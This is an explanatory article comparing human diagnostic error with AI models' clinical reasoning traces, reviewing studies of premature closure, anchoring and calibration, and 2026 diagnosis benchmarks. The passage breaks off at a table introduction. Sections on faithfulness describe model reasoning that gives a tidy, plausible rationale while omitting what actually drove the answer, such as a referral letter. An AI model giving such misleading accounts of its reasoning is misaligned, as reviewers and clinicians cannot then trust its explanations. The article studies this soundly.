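# Do AI Clinical Reasoning Traces Show the Failures Seen in Human Diagnostic Error?

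## What is a diagnostic error, and what is an AI reasoning trace?

A diagnostic error is a failure to identify a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to tell the patient what it is. Researchers who study these errors have repeatedly described three failures in doctors' reasoning: doctors settle on a diagnosis before checking it, their confidence doesn't match their accuracy, and the reasons they give are a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right or what led them to it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also diagnose from written cases. Many of them produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to look for the doctors' failures in these traces. Whether they have found the same failures or different ones given the same names depends on what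 counts as evidence of a failure.

### Diagnostic error and how common it is

The definition above follows *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, treats it as the field's authoritative definition. The committee considers a diagnosis inaccurate if it differs from the patient's true condition or lacks needed detail. It set no deadline for a "timely" diagnosis, because some conditions take months to identify and others must be diagnosed within minutes.

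This definition is based on the result, whereas several older ones required a mistake in the diagnostic process. A doctor can reason badly and still name the right disease, which the National Academies call a near miss, or reason well and be wrong because the disease looked like something else. The same is true of a model, so counting its right answers will not identify the cases where it reached one through poor reasoning.

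Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 adults admitted to internal medicine wards at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). Forty-three of the 52 came to some harm and five to major harm, meaning death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event. Marx and colleagues counted only missed opportunities, cases where staff could have made the diagnosis correctly or sooner, and excluded unavoidable errors. Earlier studies found rates between 5% and 23% for inpatients.

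The most common contributing factor, present in 40 of the 52 patients, was that doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. In half of them, the doctors gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis. One patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen, blistered leg, which the doctors took for erysipelas, a skin infection. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected a clot in the lung. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue beneath the skin.

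### How doctors reach a diagnosis

The National Academies describe diagnosis as a loop. The doctor gathers data by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. Early on, the doctor forms hypotheses about what could explain the findings. These make up the differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions ranked by likelihood and danger, which the doctor reorders as new findings come in. Once one or two conditions remain, the doctor checks whether the leading one explains all the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's risk factors, and whether the patient could have more than one disease. If not satisfied, the doctor gathers more data. Because the list also guides what the doctor looks for next, the doctor may never test for a disease that isn't on it.

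Doctors can treat a patient once they have reduced uncertainty enough to choose well, and how much is enough depends on the danger. The National Academies name aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, among the diagnoses that doctors must make early, and for these the threshold for ordering a test is low. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, describe a similar rule of thumb, that doctors should think of the worst illness that could explain the picture and rule it out. They also concede that nobody knows exactly how doctors draw a differential diagnosis from memory. Part of the diagnostic process is therefore hidden in doctors as well as in machines.

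The usual psychological account of diagnostic reasoning is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast recognition from slow analysis. In fast recognition, a doctor sees a bull's-eye rash and automatically thinks of Lyme disease, because the rash matches an illness script, a stored picture of who gets a disease, how it works and how it looks. Slow analysis is deliberate and demands more working memory. The doctor works out what else they should find if the patient had a given disease, then checks for it. Typical cases tend to trigger the fast process and unusual ones the slow. Experienced doctors rely more on recognition than novices do because they have better scripts to match against. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) still describes slow analysis as a check on hasty first impressions. However, the National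 Academies call "system 1", the common name for the fast process, an oversimplification, and they report disagreement over whether the two processes run at the same time or the slow one starts afterwards. Slow analysis can also go wrong, most obviously when the doctor lacks the relevant knowledge.

### How a model comes to write a trace

AI systems now often diagnose written cases more accurately than generalist doctors. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of medical experts, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex published cases and 80.3% of 325 emergency department cases. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1% and 46.8%, respectively. The article cautions that success in a simulation may not carry over to everyday care. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and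 Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that, on 150 primary care cases, four general-purpose models had 66.7% to 78.7% agreement with the reference diagnosis, compared with 57.0% for physicians.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies how doctors make decisions, likens this to matching illness scripts in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026). In the medical literature, the word "pneumonia" reliably follows fever and a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, and a model trained on that literature learns the pattern. The comparison fits a model's inputs and outputs, but it leaves open whether anything in the model corresponds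 to the slow, deliberate half of a doctor's thinking. The trace is the obvious place to look for evidence of this.

Models write traces because a user asks for the steps or because developers have trained them to. Developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, writing out its working before each answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. Working can help because every token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so a line such as "blood pressure differs between the arms" can influence everything that follows. But when the reward depends only on the answer, nothing in the procedure directly requires the working to be a complete or accurate record of what produced that answer. The extent to which it is such a record is called faithfulness,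 which researchers have to test by experiment.

People use the phrase "the model's reasoning" for several different texts. A full trace is everything the model generated before its answer. Some providers withhold the trace and show a summary instead. If the summary does not mention a dangerous alternative diagnosis, the reader cannot tell whether the trace lacked it or the summary dropped it. When a user requests a rationale after the answer, the model generates it with the answer already in its input, so the rationale cannot have produced the answer. A doctor's note is often more like a requested rationale than a trace, since doctors tend to write it after they have made up their minds. Comparing notes with traces therefore means comparing texts from different points in the process.

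Outsiders can get full traces from only some models. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models from 12 developers on OncoRounds, their set of simulated blood cancer cases. Seventeen models returned full traces, six returned only summaries and nine returned no reasoning at all. The six were from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Google's Gemini series, so a study of full traces leaves out some of the most widely used systems. Braitsch and colleagues classified the models themselves and counted Anthropic's Claude models among those with full traces, but text returned through a provider's interface comes with no proof that it is complete.

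### Three levels of evidence

A failure signature is an observable pattern that researchers treat as a sign of a particular reasoning failure. The name of a failure is a poor guide to its signature because sources define the names differently. Premature closure usually means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately, anchoring means holding to a first impression when later findings count against it, and search satisficing means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. The National Academies treat premature closure and search satisficing as the same failure, while Braitsch and colleagues label them separately. Réa-Neto and Vieira use search satisficing to mean losing interest in further abnormalities after finding the first. In *Demystifying cognitive bias in the diagnostic process for frontline clinicians and educators*, Cunningham, Cook and colleagues (2025) note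 that the literature describes more than 100 biases, many of which overlap. They class anchoring as a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects to see. Two studies that both report "anchoring" can therefore have observed different things.

It is safer to ask where the pattern appeared. There are three places to look.

- In behaviour: what the doctor or model asked for, what it left unasked, and at what point it committed to an answer. Hospital records hold much of this for doctors. For models, a test such as OncoRounds logs every request.
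- In the text: what the note or trace says, such as whether it lists alternatives or mentions the finding that does not fit. A reviewer, or another AI model acting as grader, reads the text and scores or labels it.
- In cause: what actually changed the answer. The evidence comes from a perturbation test, in which an experimenter alters the case or the reasoning text and observes whether the answer moves.

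Evidence at one level cannot replace evidence at another. A trace can list four alternative diagnoses in good order while the model never requests the scan that would distinguish them. A trace can also look hasty because the case was easy. Behaviour is ambiguous too, since a model that stops after two requests may have stopped because its instructions discouraged more. Causal evidence answers the question most directly, and it is easier to get from models than from doctors, because a doctor who is shown a case again with one line removed cannot be made to forget the first reading. An experimenter can restart a model from the same point as often as needed, and should run each version several times because the model's answers vary from run to run.

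### An invented case

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His electrocardiogram (ECG) suggests that part of the heart muscle is short of blood, and his troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is slightly raised. The referral letter says "probable heart attack". His blood pressure is 40 points lower in the left arm than in the right. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the aorta, and it has cut off one of the arteries that feed the heart, which explains the ECG. A CT scan with contrast dye would show the tear, but the doctor and the AI model both answer "heart attack". Heparin, a blood thinner that doctors commonly give for a heart attack, could make the bleeding worse.

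| Failure | In the doctor's note | In the model's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Settling too early | "Chest pain, ECG changes, troponin up. Heart attack. Start heparin." The note gives no other possible cause, and the doctor orders no scan. | The second sentence names a heart attack and the rest fits the findings to it. The model answers without requesting a scan. |
| Confidence that does not follow accuracy | "Definite heart attack." The doctor writes "definite" about as often when wrong as when right. | "I am 95% confident." Across many cases, far fewer than 95% of the answers given with that figure are right. |
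| Stated reasons that reveal little | A tidy argument from the chest pain, the ECG and the troponin to a heart attack. The doctor had in fact taken the diagnosis from the referral letter. | The same tidy argument, with no mention of the letter. When an experimenter deletes "probable heart attack" from the letter, the answer changes to dissection. |

The early commitment is visible in this one encounter from the missing scan and alternatives. Detecting poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right, requires a run of cases. Someone whose "95% confident" answers are right 95% of the time will still be wrong in one case out of twenty, and this patient could be that case.

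The unhelpful reasons are the hardest to catch by reading. Every finding in the tidy argument is true of the patient, and a reviewer who did not know about the dissection might give it a good mark. Deleting three words from the letter and running the model again exposes their influence, but a reviewer studying the doctor's reasoning has only the note, the order history and whatever the doctor remembers.

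## Why do doctors settle on a diagnosis too early?

Most of the evidence about doctors who settle too early comes from notes, orders and recollections that researchers reviewed after the diagnosis had proved wrong. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) used such material to build a classification that later studies still use. The researchers collected 100 errors by internists, who specialise in adult internal medicine, from hospital quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. For each case, the researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed the factors that had contributed to the error.

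The researchers sorted the causes of the 100 errors into no-fault, system-related and cognitive. A no-fault error is one that nobody could reasonably have avoided. System-related factors include poor procedures, teamwork and communication, and cognitive factors lie in the doctor's own thinking. Seven cases were purely no-fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors, almost six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the 100 errors and system-related factors to 65%. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, only 28% were purely cognitive and 19% purely system-related, which leaves 46% with both.

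The most common single cause was premature closure, which Graber and colleagues defined as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Missing knowledge was rare, with a share of around 3% in the 100 cases, according to Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2021) in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

These figures link premature closure to most wrong diagnoses, but they don't show that it caused them. Nobody reviewed a matching set of correct diagnoses, where doctors might also have stopped early very often. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) reviewed 70 simulated emergencies in which first-year doctors treated a computerised mannequin while actors played the other staff. Two assessors watched the recordings and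 found premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions, yet the doctors reached the right diagnosis in about 85%. At least 42 of the 70 sessions therefore had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis.

### Five biases from Croskerry's catalogue

Researchers' names for these failures come largely from Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who published a catalogue of them in 2003. He called them "cognitive dispositions to respond", a more neutral term than "biases". Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* contains an adapted version with 32 entries, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common a disease is) and "yin-yang out" (the belief that, after exhaustive tests, nothing more can be learned). Researchers have since applied five of Croskerry's terms to AI models. The right-hand column below uses the earlier example of an invented patient whose torn aorta looked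 like a heart attack.

| Term | Meaning in the catalogue | What the patient's doctor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it | Start treatment for a heart attack without the CT scan that could show a tear |
| Anchoring | Locking on to striking features of the first presentation too early, then failing to adjust to later information | Stay with "heart attack" after a nurse reports different blood pressures in the two arms |
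| Confirmation bias | Looking for evidence that supports the diagnosis and not for evidence that would refute it | Repeat the troponin test, which can only add support, and order no scan |
| Search satisficing | Calling off the search after finding something | Find the damaged heart muscle and never ask whether the patient has a second problem |
| Availability | Judging a disease to be likelier because it comes readily to mind | Think of a heart attack because three patients had one this week |

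In the catalogue's examples of search satisficing, a doctor gets the first finding right but can miss a second fracture, a second swallowed poison or a second disease. Premature closure instead concerns the main diagnosis.

Overlap between biases can distort results. The assessors in the simulation study used a questionnaire with two items for each bias. One of the items for premature closure was whether the doctor tended "to anchor on to salient feature early". Prakash and colleagues found a significant association between anchoring and premature closure, but some of it must come from the wording of that item.

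The list also mixes causes with results. Availability explains how a wrong idea occurs to the doctor, while premature closure means only that the doctor stopped looking after reaching it, for whatever reason.

### An experiment that timed the reading

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to directly observe people settling on a diagnosis too early. They reasoned that a misleading detail could cause an error in two ways. It could make the reader accept a diagnosis at once and skim the rest, which would take less time, or it could make the reader weigh two diagnoses against each other, which would take more.

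Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions, with a misleading detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with abdominal pain has cirrhosis of the liver, and the misleading detail is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. A student misled by this detail would answer "recurrent prostate cancer". The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. The researchers divided this time by the number of words because the versions differed in length. Two judges scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

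| Version of the case | Mean accuracy | Share of diagnoses that followed the misleading detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading detail | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Detail at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| Detail at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

Students were less accurate with the misleading detail in either position, and the difference between the two positions was not statistically significant. Reading time fell significantly, by about 11%, only when the detail came first. In that case, students read both the history and the physical examination faster. They also seemed to read the laboratory results faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Nothing in the data suggests that students were weighing competing diagnoses, which would have slowed them down.

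Al Essa and colleagues conclude that they have measured premature closure directly, where earlier researchers had only inferred it. They also reject Croskerry's classification of it as a bias. They argue that misleading information makes the doctor confident in an early wrong idea, and that the doctor stops early because of that confidence.

The experiment shows that an early misleading detail makes students both quicker and more often wrong. It did not measure confidence, so the idea that the detail makes students confident, and that confidence makes them stop, is a hypothesis. The analysis also compares averages between versions, so it does not show whether the students who hurried were the ones who went wrong. The row for late details shows that students followed a late detail almost as often as an early one, although they had already read the rest of the case and the detail could not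 have made them skim it. A misleading detail can evidently cause an error without causing skimming.

Al Essa and colleagues note that faster reading could equally be confirmation bias, with students reading on only to find support for their first idea. They also note that the instructions may well have encouraged the behaviour under study, because they told students to picture a busy emergency room, work as fast as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct".

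### Bias or missing knowledge?

Even without a misleading detail, the students scored only 0.27, so such details can't explain most of their errors. The main rival explanation is that doctors go wrong mainly because they lack knowledge, as Geoff Norman, a Canadian researcher in medical education, has argued for years. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) restates the case for all of medicine, and *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024), by much the same group, does so for emergency doctors. The second paper compares fast and slow thinking to engines and knowledge to their fuel, and attributes wrong diagnoses to problems with knowledge. Knowledge here means mainly what a doctor has absorbed from thousands of patients, and only secondarily what is in textbooks.

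On this view, "premature closure" is often a misdescription. The doctor who never ordered a scan for the patient with the torn aorta may not have known that a torn aorta can produce the ECG of a heart attack. If so, the doctor thought there was nothing left to check, and a reviewer who writes that the doctor closed too early adds nothing to saying that the doctor had the wrong diagnosis in mind. In the Swiss hospital study, Marx and colleagues found that doctors had failed to order appropriate tests in 31 of the 52 patients with an error, which could be because they stopped early or because they did not know what to look for.

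Supporters of this view have three main pieces of evidence, one of which concerns speed. In the studies that Pelaccia and colleagues review, giving doctors more time did not make them more accurate. It should have if hasty recognition produces errors and slow analysis corrects them. In one study, doctors saw ECGs and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and one second and had to say whether each was normal. They were right roughly 70% to 83% of the time and did only slightly better with the longer exposures. Pelaccia and colleagues also note that faster diagnoses tend to be more accurate, but this is weak evidence by itself because doctors diagnose easy cases both faster and more accurately.

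Another is that bias is hard to identify. The same review reports that specialists in diagnostic error agree no better than chance on which biases a case contains.

Finally, knowledge gaps turn up when researchers can look for them. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) gave 88 students in Munich eight cases of breathlessness on a computer that logged every result they opened, and asked them to explain each diagnosis in writing. The students were wrong in 304 of 704 attempts. The researchers attributed 24% of these errors to poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to missing knowledge, and 10% to premature closure. One student noticed that a culture had grown acid-resistant rods, could not remember which microbe that meant, and settled for "infection". The patient had tuberculosis. A reviewer who had only the chart could easily have called this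 premature closure. Braun and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the 2005 study, whose records may not have contained enough detail to show what the doctors did not know.

Students know less than doctors. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same method with 24 practising physicians and five hormonal diseases. Of 52 errors, they attributed nine to premature closure, as many as they attributed to missing knowledge (eight) and missing skill (one) combined. One physician, without opening any laboratory results or scans, diagnosed migraine in a patient whose adrenal glands were overproducing a hormone.

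On the other side, Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, defend teaching doctors about biases. They argue that the steps of clinical reasoning happen fast, are rarely recorded and may be hidden even from the doctor. If they are right, a shortage of documented bias is weak evidence that bias is rare. But the same argument would excuse a shortage of evidence for almost anything, so those who blame bias also need positive evidence.

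Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, gave 75 people cases in which contradictory information appeared halfway through. The participants were split equally among medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and senior physicians. The senior physicians knew more medicine, but level of training was not associated with accuracy. The people who did well asked for more rounds of information and changed their leading diagnosis when new facts contradicted it. This looks like a difference in habits, although someone who knows what else the illness could be also has more reason to keep asking.

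The student experiment is stronger evidence here, even if one doubts its claims about confidence. Each student received a randomly chosen version of a case, so knowledge was on average the same across the three versions. Accuracy still fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the case opened with a misleading detail, and missing knowledge alone cannot explain that fall.

A test of knowledge that does not depend on the diagnosis would separate the two explanations. A researcher could ask each doctor which findings distinguish the missed disease from the one the doctor chose. If doctors who can answer still miss the disease, "premature closure" describes a real failure to use knowledge. The term is redundant if only doctors who cannot answer miss it. Al Essa and colleagues report that some of them have run similar experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew the distinguishing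 findings well enough. They too think lack of knowledge makes doctors susceptible, but they still blame the misleading detail for the error.

If premature closure came from missing knowledge, it should become rarer as doctors gain experience. Braun and colleagues observe that it seems to become more common, but they base this on its share of all errors, which rises automatically when doctors stop making errors from lack of knowledge. Per case attempted, premature closure occurred 29 times in 704 for the Munich students and 9 times in 111 for the physicians. This comparison isn't fair either, because Frey and colleagues deliberately picked the five cases that had produced the most errors in a pilot. A proper test would give students and senior doctors the same cases.

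It would also help to compare right and wrong diagnoses without relying on a reviewer who knows the outcome. Frey and colleagues nearly did this, using software that recorded physicians' behaviour whether or not they were correct. Physicians spent a median of 199 seconds on test results in the cases they got wrong and 250 seconds in those they got right, a difference that only just reached significance. Total time per case and the number of results opened did not differ significantly. The shorter time on test results could mean that physicians had already settled on a diagnosis, or that they could not interpret the results.

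*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to a comparable degree. That fits Frey's physicians, but not the Munich students, for whom gaps in knowledge and skill outnumbered premature closure by four to one, or the 2005 internists, for whom missing knowledge was rarely a factor. The proportion seems to depend on who is diagnosing what and on how much the researcher can see, so a single ratio for all doctors is probably not worth looking for. The most plausible account combines the two causes. Something in the case suggests a wrong diagnosis, and whether the doctor rejects it depends largely on their knowledge of the alternatives.

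### What helps

The dispute matters in practice because each side recommends different training. If bias is to blame, doctors should learn to recognise it and slow down. Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed checklists for this purpose. A general checklist would make the doctor pause and reflect, and a specific one would list the dangerous diagnoses for a given symptom.

Training doctors to spot their own biases has had poor results in trials. In their review, Pelaccia and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned some senior medical students on an emergency rotation to lessons in "cognitive forcing", a set of mental routines for catching and overriding a bias. These students made as many diagnostic errors on test cases as students without the lessons. Debiasing checklists also failed to improve ECG reading. Jonathan Sherbino, who led the trial with students, also co-wrote the review,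 so it is not a neutral summary, but the null results are consistent across specialties and levels of training. Checklists with medical content have looked more promising. In one comparison, a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case significantly improved accuracy, while a list of questions about biased thinking did not.

Those who favor the knowledge explanation prefer practice on contrasting cases. According to the same review, students who learned to read ECGs from a mixture of conditions, instead of one condition at a time, were about 50% more accurate on new ECGs. This shows that they learned to tell the conditions apart, but not that they went on to make fewer errors with patients.

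Reconsidering the first diagnosis has produced the largest improvements, but the study that found them has a serious weakness. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013), nine experienced nephrologists (kidney specialists) and six nephrology residents worked on ten kidney cases. They first committed to a diagnosis based on a few opening facts, then received the rest of the case with instructions for analysing it. For half the cases, they had to list the possible diagnoses and write down which findings fitted each one, which did not, and which expected findings were missing. For the other half, they drew a diagram of the possible causes and worked through it.

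The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% and the residents' from 40.0% to 70.0%. Participants changed 35% of their diagnoses, and 96% of the changes were from wrong to right. But they also received new information between their first and second answers, and no comparison group received that information without the instructions. Some of the improvement, possibly most of it, must have come from knowing more about the patient. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, even though the cases contained enough information to solve them. The specialists also skipped the diagram in 70% of the cases where they were asked to draw one, which suggests that doctors on a busy ward might not follow the whole procedure.

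Other experiments had doctors reconsider a case without new facts. The benefits were smaller and depended on who was reflecting. In one experiment, residents improved on complex cases and had no room to improve on simple ones, while medical students improved only on simple ones. This fits the knowledge account, since reviewing the findings helps only people who understand them. Premature closure may also have contributed, because the residents evidently had knowledge they hadn't used the first time.

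Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Cognitive interventions to reduce diagnostic error* summarises a 2012 review by Graber and others, which found that many proposed remedies had never been tested and that most tests involved trainees in artificial settings. In such experiments, the researcher also tells doctors when to think again, whereas doctors at work have to identify the doubtful cases themselves. Frey's physicians felt just as sure of their wrong diagnoses as of their right ones.

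## Do AI models settle on a diagnosis too early?

AI models often commit to a diagnosis before they have the information it depends on. In 2026 several research groups measured how often this happens and described their results using concepts applied to doctors' errors: premature closure, anchoring and search satisficing. *CLIMB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for patients with several diseases at once, cautions that these concepts do not identify the mechanism behind a model's mistake. The tests also differ in what they allow a model to do. A model that could have requested a scan and didn't has failed differently from one that had to choose from a list without the right answer.

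### How much do models ask before answering?

OncoRounds, the test by Braitsch and colleagues, comes closest to a doctor's situation because the model has to decide what information to request. One of the researchers, a haematologist, wrote 20 new cases so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Most involve a blood cancer that has returned or resisted treatment. In the first of three rounds, the model can obtain a history, basic blood tests and simple scans. The second round adds biopsies and further imaging, and the third adds genetic tests and the full treatment history. At each turn, the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Copies of another model, GPT-5 Mini, then mark the answer against the haematologist's.

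The 32 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest, at 40.2%. Newer models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and score.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
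| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis incorrect | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

Models made fewer requests in the second round than in the first, but they still obtained the same share of the available information. That share dropped in the third round, when many models committed to a treatment plan without looking at the genetic results that should have determined it.

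Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation can't establish that, because a stronger model may both request more information and have more medical knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made almost the same number of requests per round (4.3 and 4.1), yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8%, about 25 points higher than Llama.

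In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test in which models interview simulated patients, allowing longer interviews barely improved accuracy compared with short ones. The extra questions were mostly similar to earlier ones and uncovered little. Insufficient questioning featured in roughly 30% of the wrong diagnoses, so most of the errors need another explanation.

The instructions may also explain part of the drop in the last round of OncoRounds. The prompt for that round called for a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan, and some models interpreted this as an instruction to stop requesting information. In one case, the summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentions that genetic results and the treatment history are available on request, then concludes, "So it seems I can't request. I must solve." Requests were also risky because OncoRounds cancelled a case after too many invalid ones, and about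 41% of all requests brought no new information, often because the result was not available yet. A model could therefore have stopped for reasons unrelated to how strong the evidence for its diagnosis was. The experiment on medical students had a similar problem, since its instructions told them to hurry. Rerunning the last round with a neutral prompt would show how much of the drop remains.

### Do wrong first diagnoses persist?

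Braitsch and colleagues also compared first-round and last-round diagnoses in 630 pairs of model and case, and report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring".

| First-round diagnosis | Correct in the last round | Not fully correct in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (307 pairs) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Partly correct or incorrect (323 pairs) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

The paper says that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones. This is a mistake, because the rate was 65.6% for incorrect diagnoses and 49.2% for correct ones, which is only a third higher. The authors may have meant that models kept wrong diagnoses nearly twice as often as they corrected them.

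Even the smaller difference is mostly because only 41.6% of the pairs ended with a correct diagnosis. If the last diagnosis were unrelated to the first, about 58% of the wrong first diagnoses would still have ended wrong, and about 42% of the right ones would have ended right. Both actual figures are seven or eight points higher, so first diagnoses persisted a little more than chance would predict, but right ones did so about as much as wrong ones. Some persistence is inevitable because some cases are easier than others and some models are better.

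The standard for a correct answer also rose from round to round, and the comparison counted partly correct answers as wrong. In one case, the expected first-round diagnosis was "acute leukemia" with a recurrent clot in the lung. By the last round, a correct answer had to specify relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, its genetic category in the World Health Organization's 2022 classification, the clot and right-sided heart failure. Of the 19 models that were right at first, 18 counted as having deteriorated. In another case, models began with a bone marrow disorder called myelodysplastic syndrome and correctly changed to acute myeloid leukaemia when the evidence changed, which is the opposite of anchoring. Most then lost marks for an incomplete classification, and 26 of 29 counted as having deteriorated.

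Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that most of the deterioration was of this kind, and argue that models anchored on an initial level of detail rather than on a wrong disease. But a model that never requests the genetic results can't name the genetic subtype, so in many cases the low number of requests would explain the missing detail without any anchoring.

The models also saw their marks from earlier rounds. In one trace that Braitsch and colleagues present as an example of anchoring, Qwen3 Next 80B keeps a wrong diagnosis after noting that the previous answer was "partially correct". That feedback would give a doctor good reason to keep the diagnosis too.

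Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, ran a cleaner test of persistence because the right answer to each case stayed the same. They split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. The models could not request information. In one version, they received the question and answer options first, were told to wait until they had enough information before answering, and could change their answer later. In the other, the question came only with the last piece.

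When models saw the question first, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, but the timing varied greatly between models. In cases with nine turns, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases as soon as it saw the question and the options, before it received any facts about the patient. That looks more like failing to follow the instruction to wait than misjudging the evidence.

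Whether the early answers did lasting damage is clearest from the 600 cases based on the US medical licensing exam.

| Model | First answer correct, question first | Final answer correct, question first | Correct, question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
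| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% |

For the three commercial models at the top, answering early made almost no difference in the end. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20% of these cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. An early answer that a model readily revises is a working hypothesis, which good doctors also form, but it is still dangerous if the user acts on it without supplying the rest of the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the opposite problem. In 22% of these cases, it still had not answered after receiving all the information, and its percentages appear to exclude those cases.

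By contrast, MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, hardly improved as the rest of the case came in, although it did far better when the question came last. Its knowledge was the same in both versions, so the early answer itself seems to have caused the difference. This result, from one of the weakest models, is the best evidence of anchoring in any of these studies.

Fang and colleagues also report that laboratory results trigger early answers. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results 75% of the time when they came at turn 2, but 14% at turn 5 and 8% at turn 10. The two later figures mean little, because the model had probably answered many cases before the results arrived. The sample was also small, since the percentages match a total of 36 cases. Answering when blood test results arrive may be reasonable for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly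 from those tests.

### Is answering without a right option the same failure?

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure more broadly, as giving any answer, recommendation or clinical guidance when it would have been safer to ask for clarification, abstain, send the patient for urgent care or refuse. They tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026.

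Handler and colleagues took 990 multiple-choice questions, about half from MedQA, which resembles the US licensing exam, and half from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions. The prompt allowed models to abstain if no option was appropriate, but they still chose a wrong option 53% to 82% of the time. The researchers then added a safety prompt, which told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table gives the rate of inappropriate answers before and after the safety prompt. Its last two rows cover health conversations, for which the safety prompt was worded differently.

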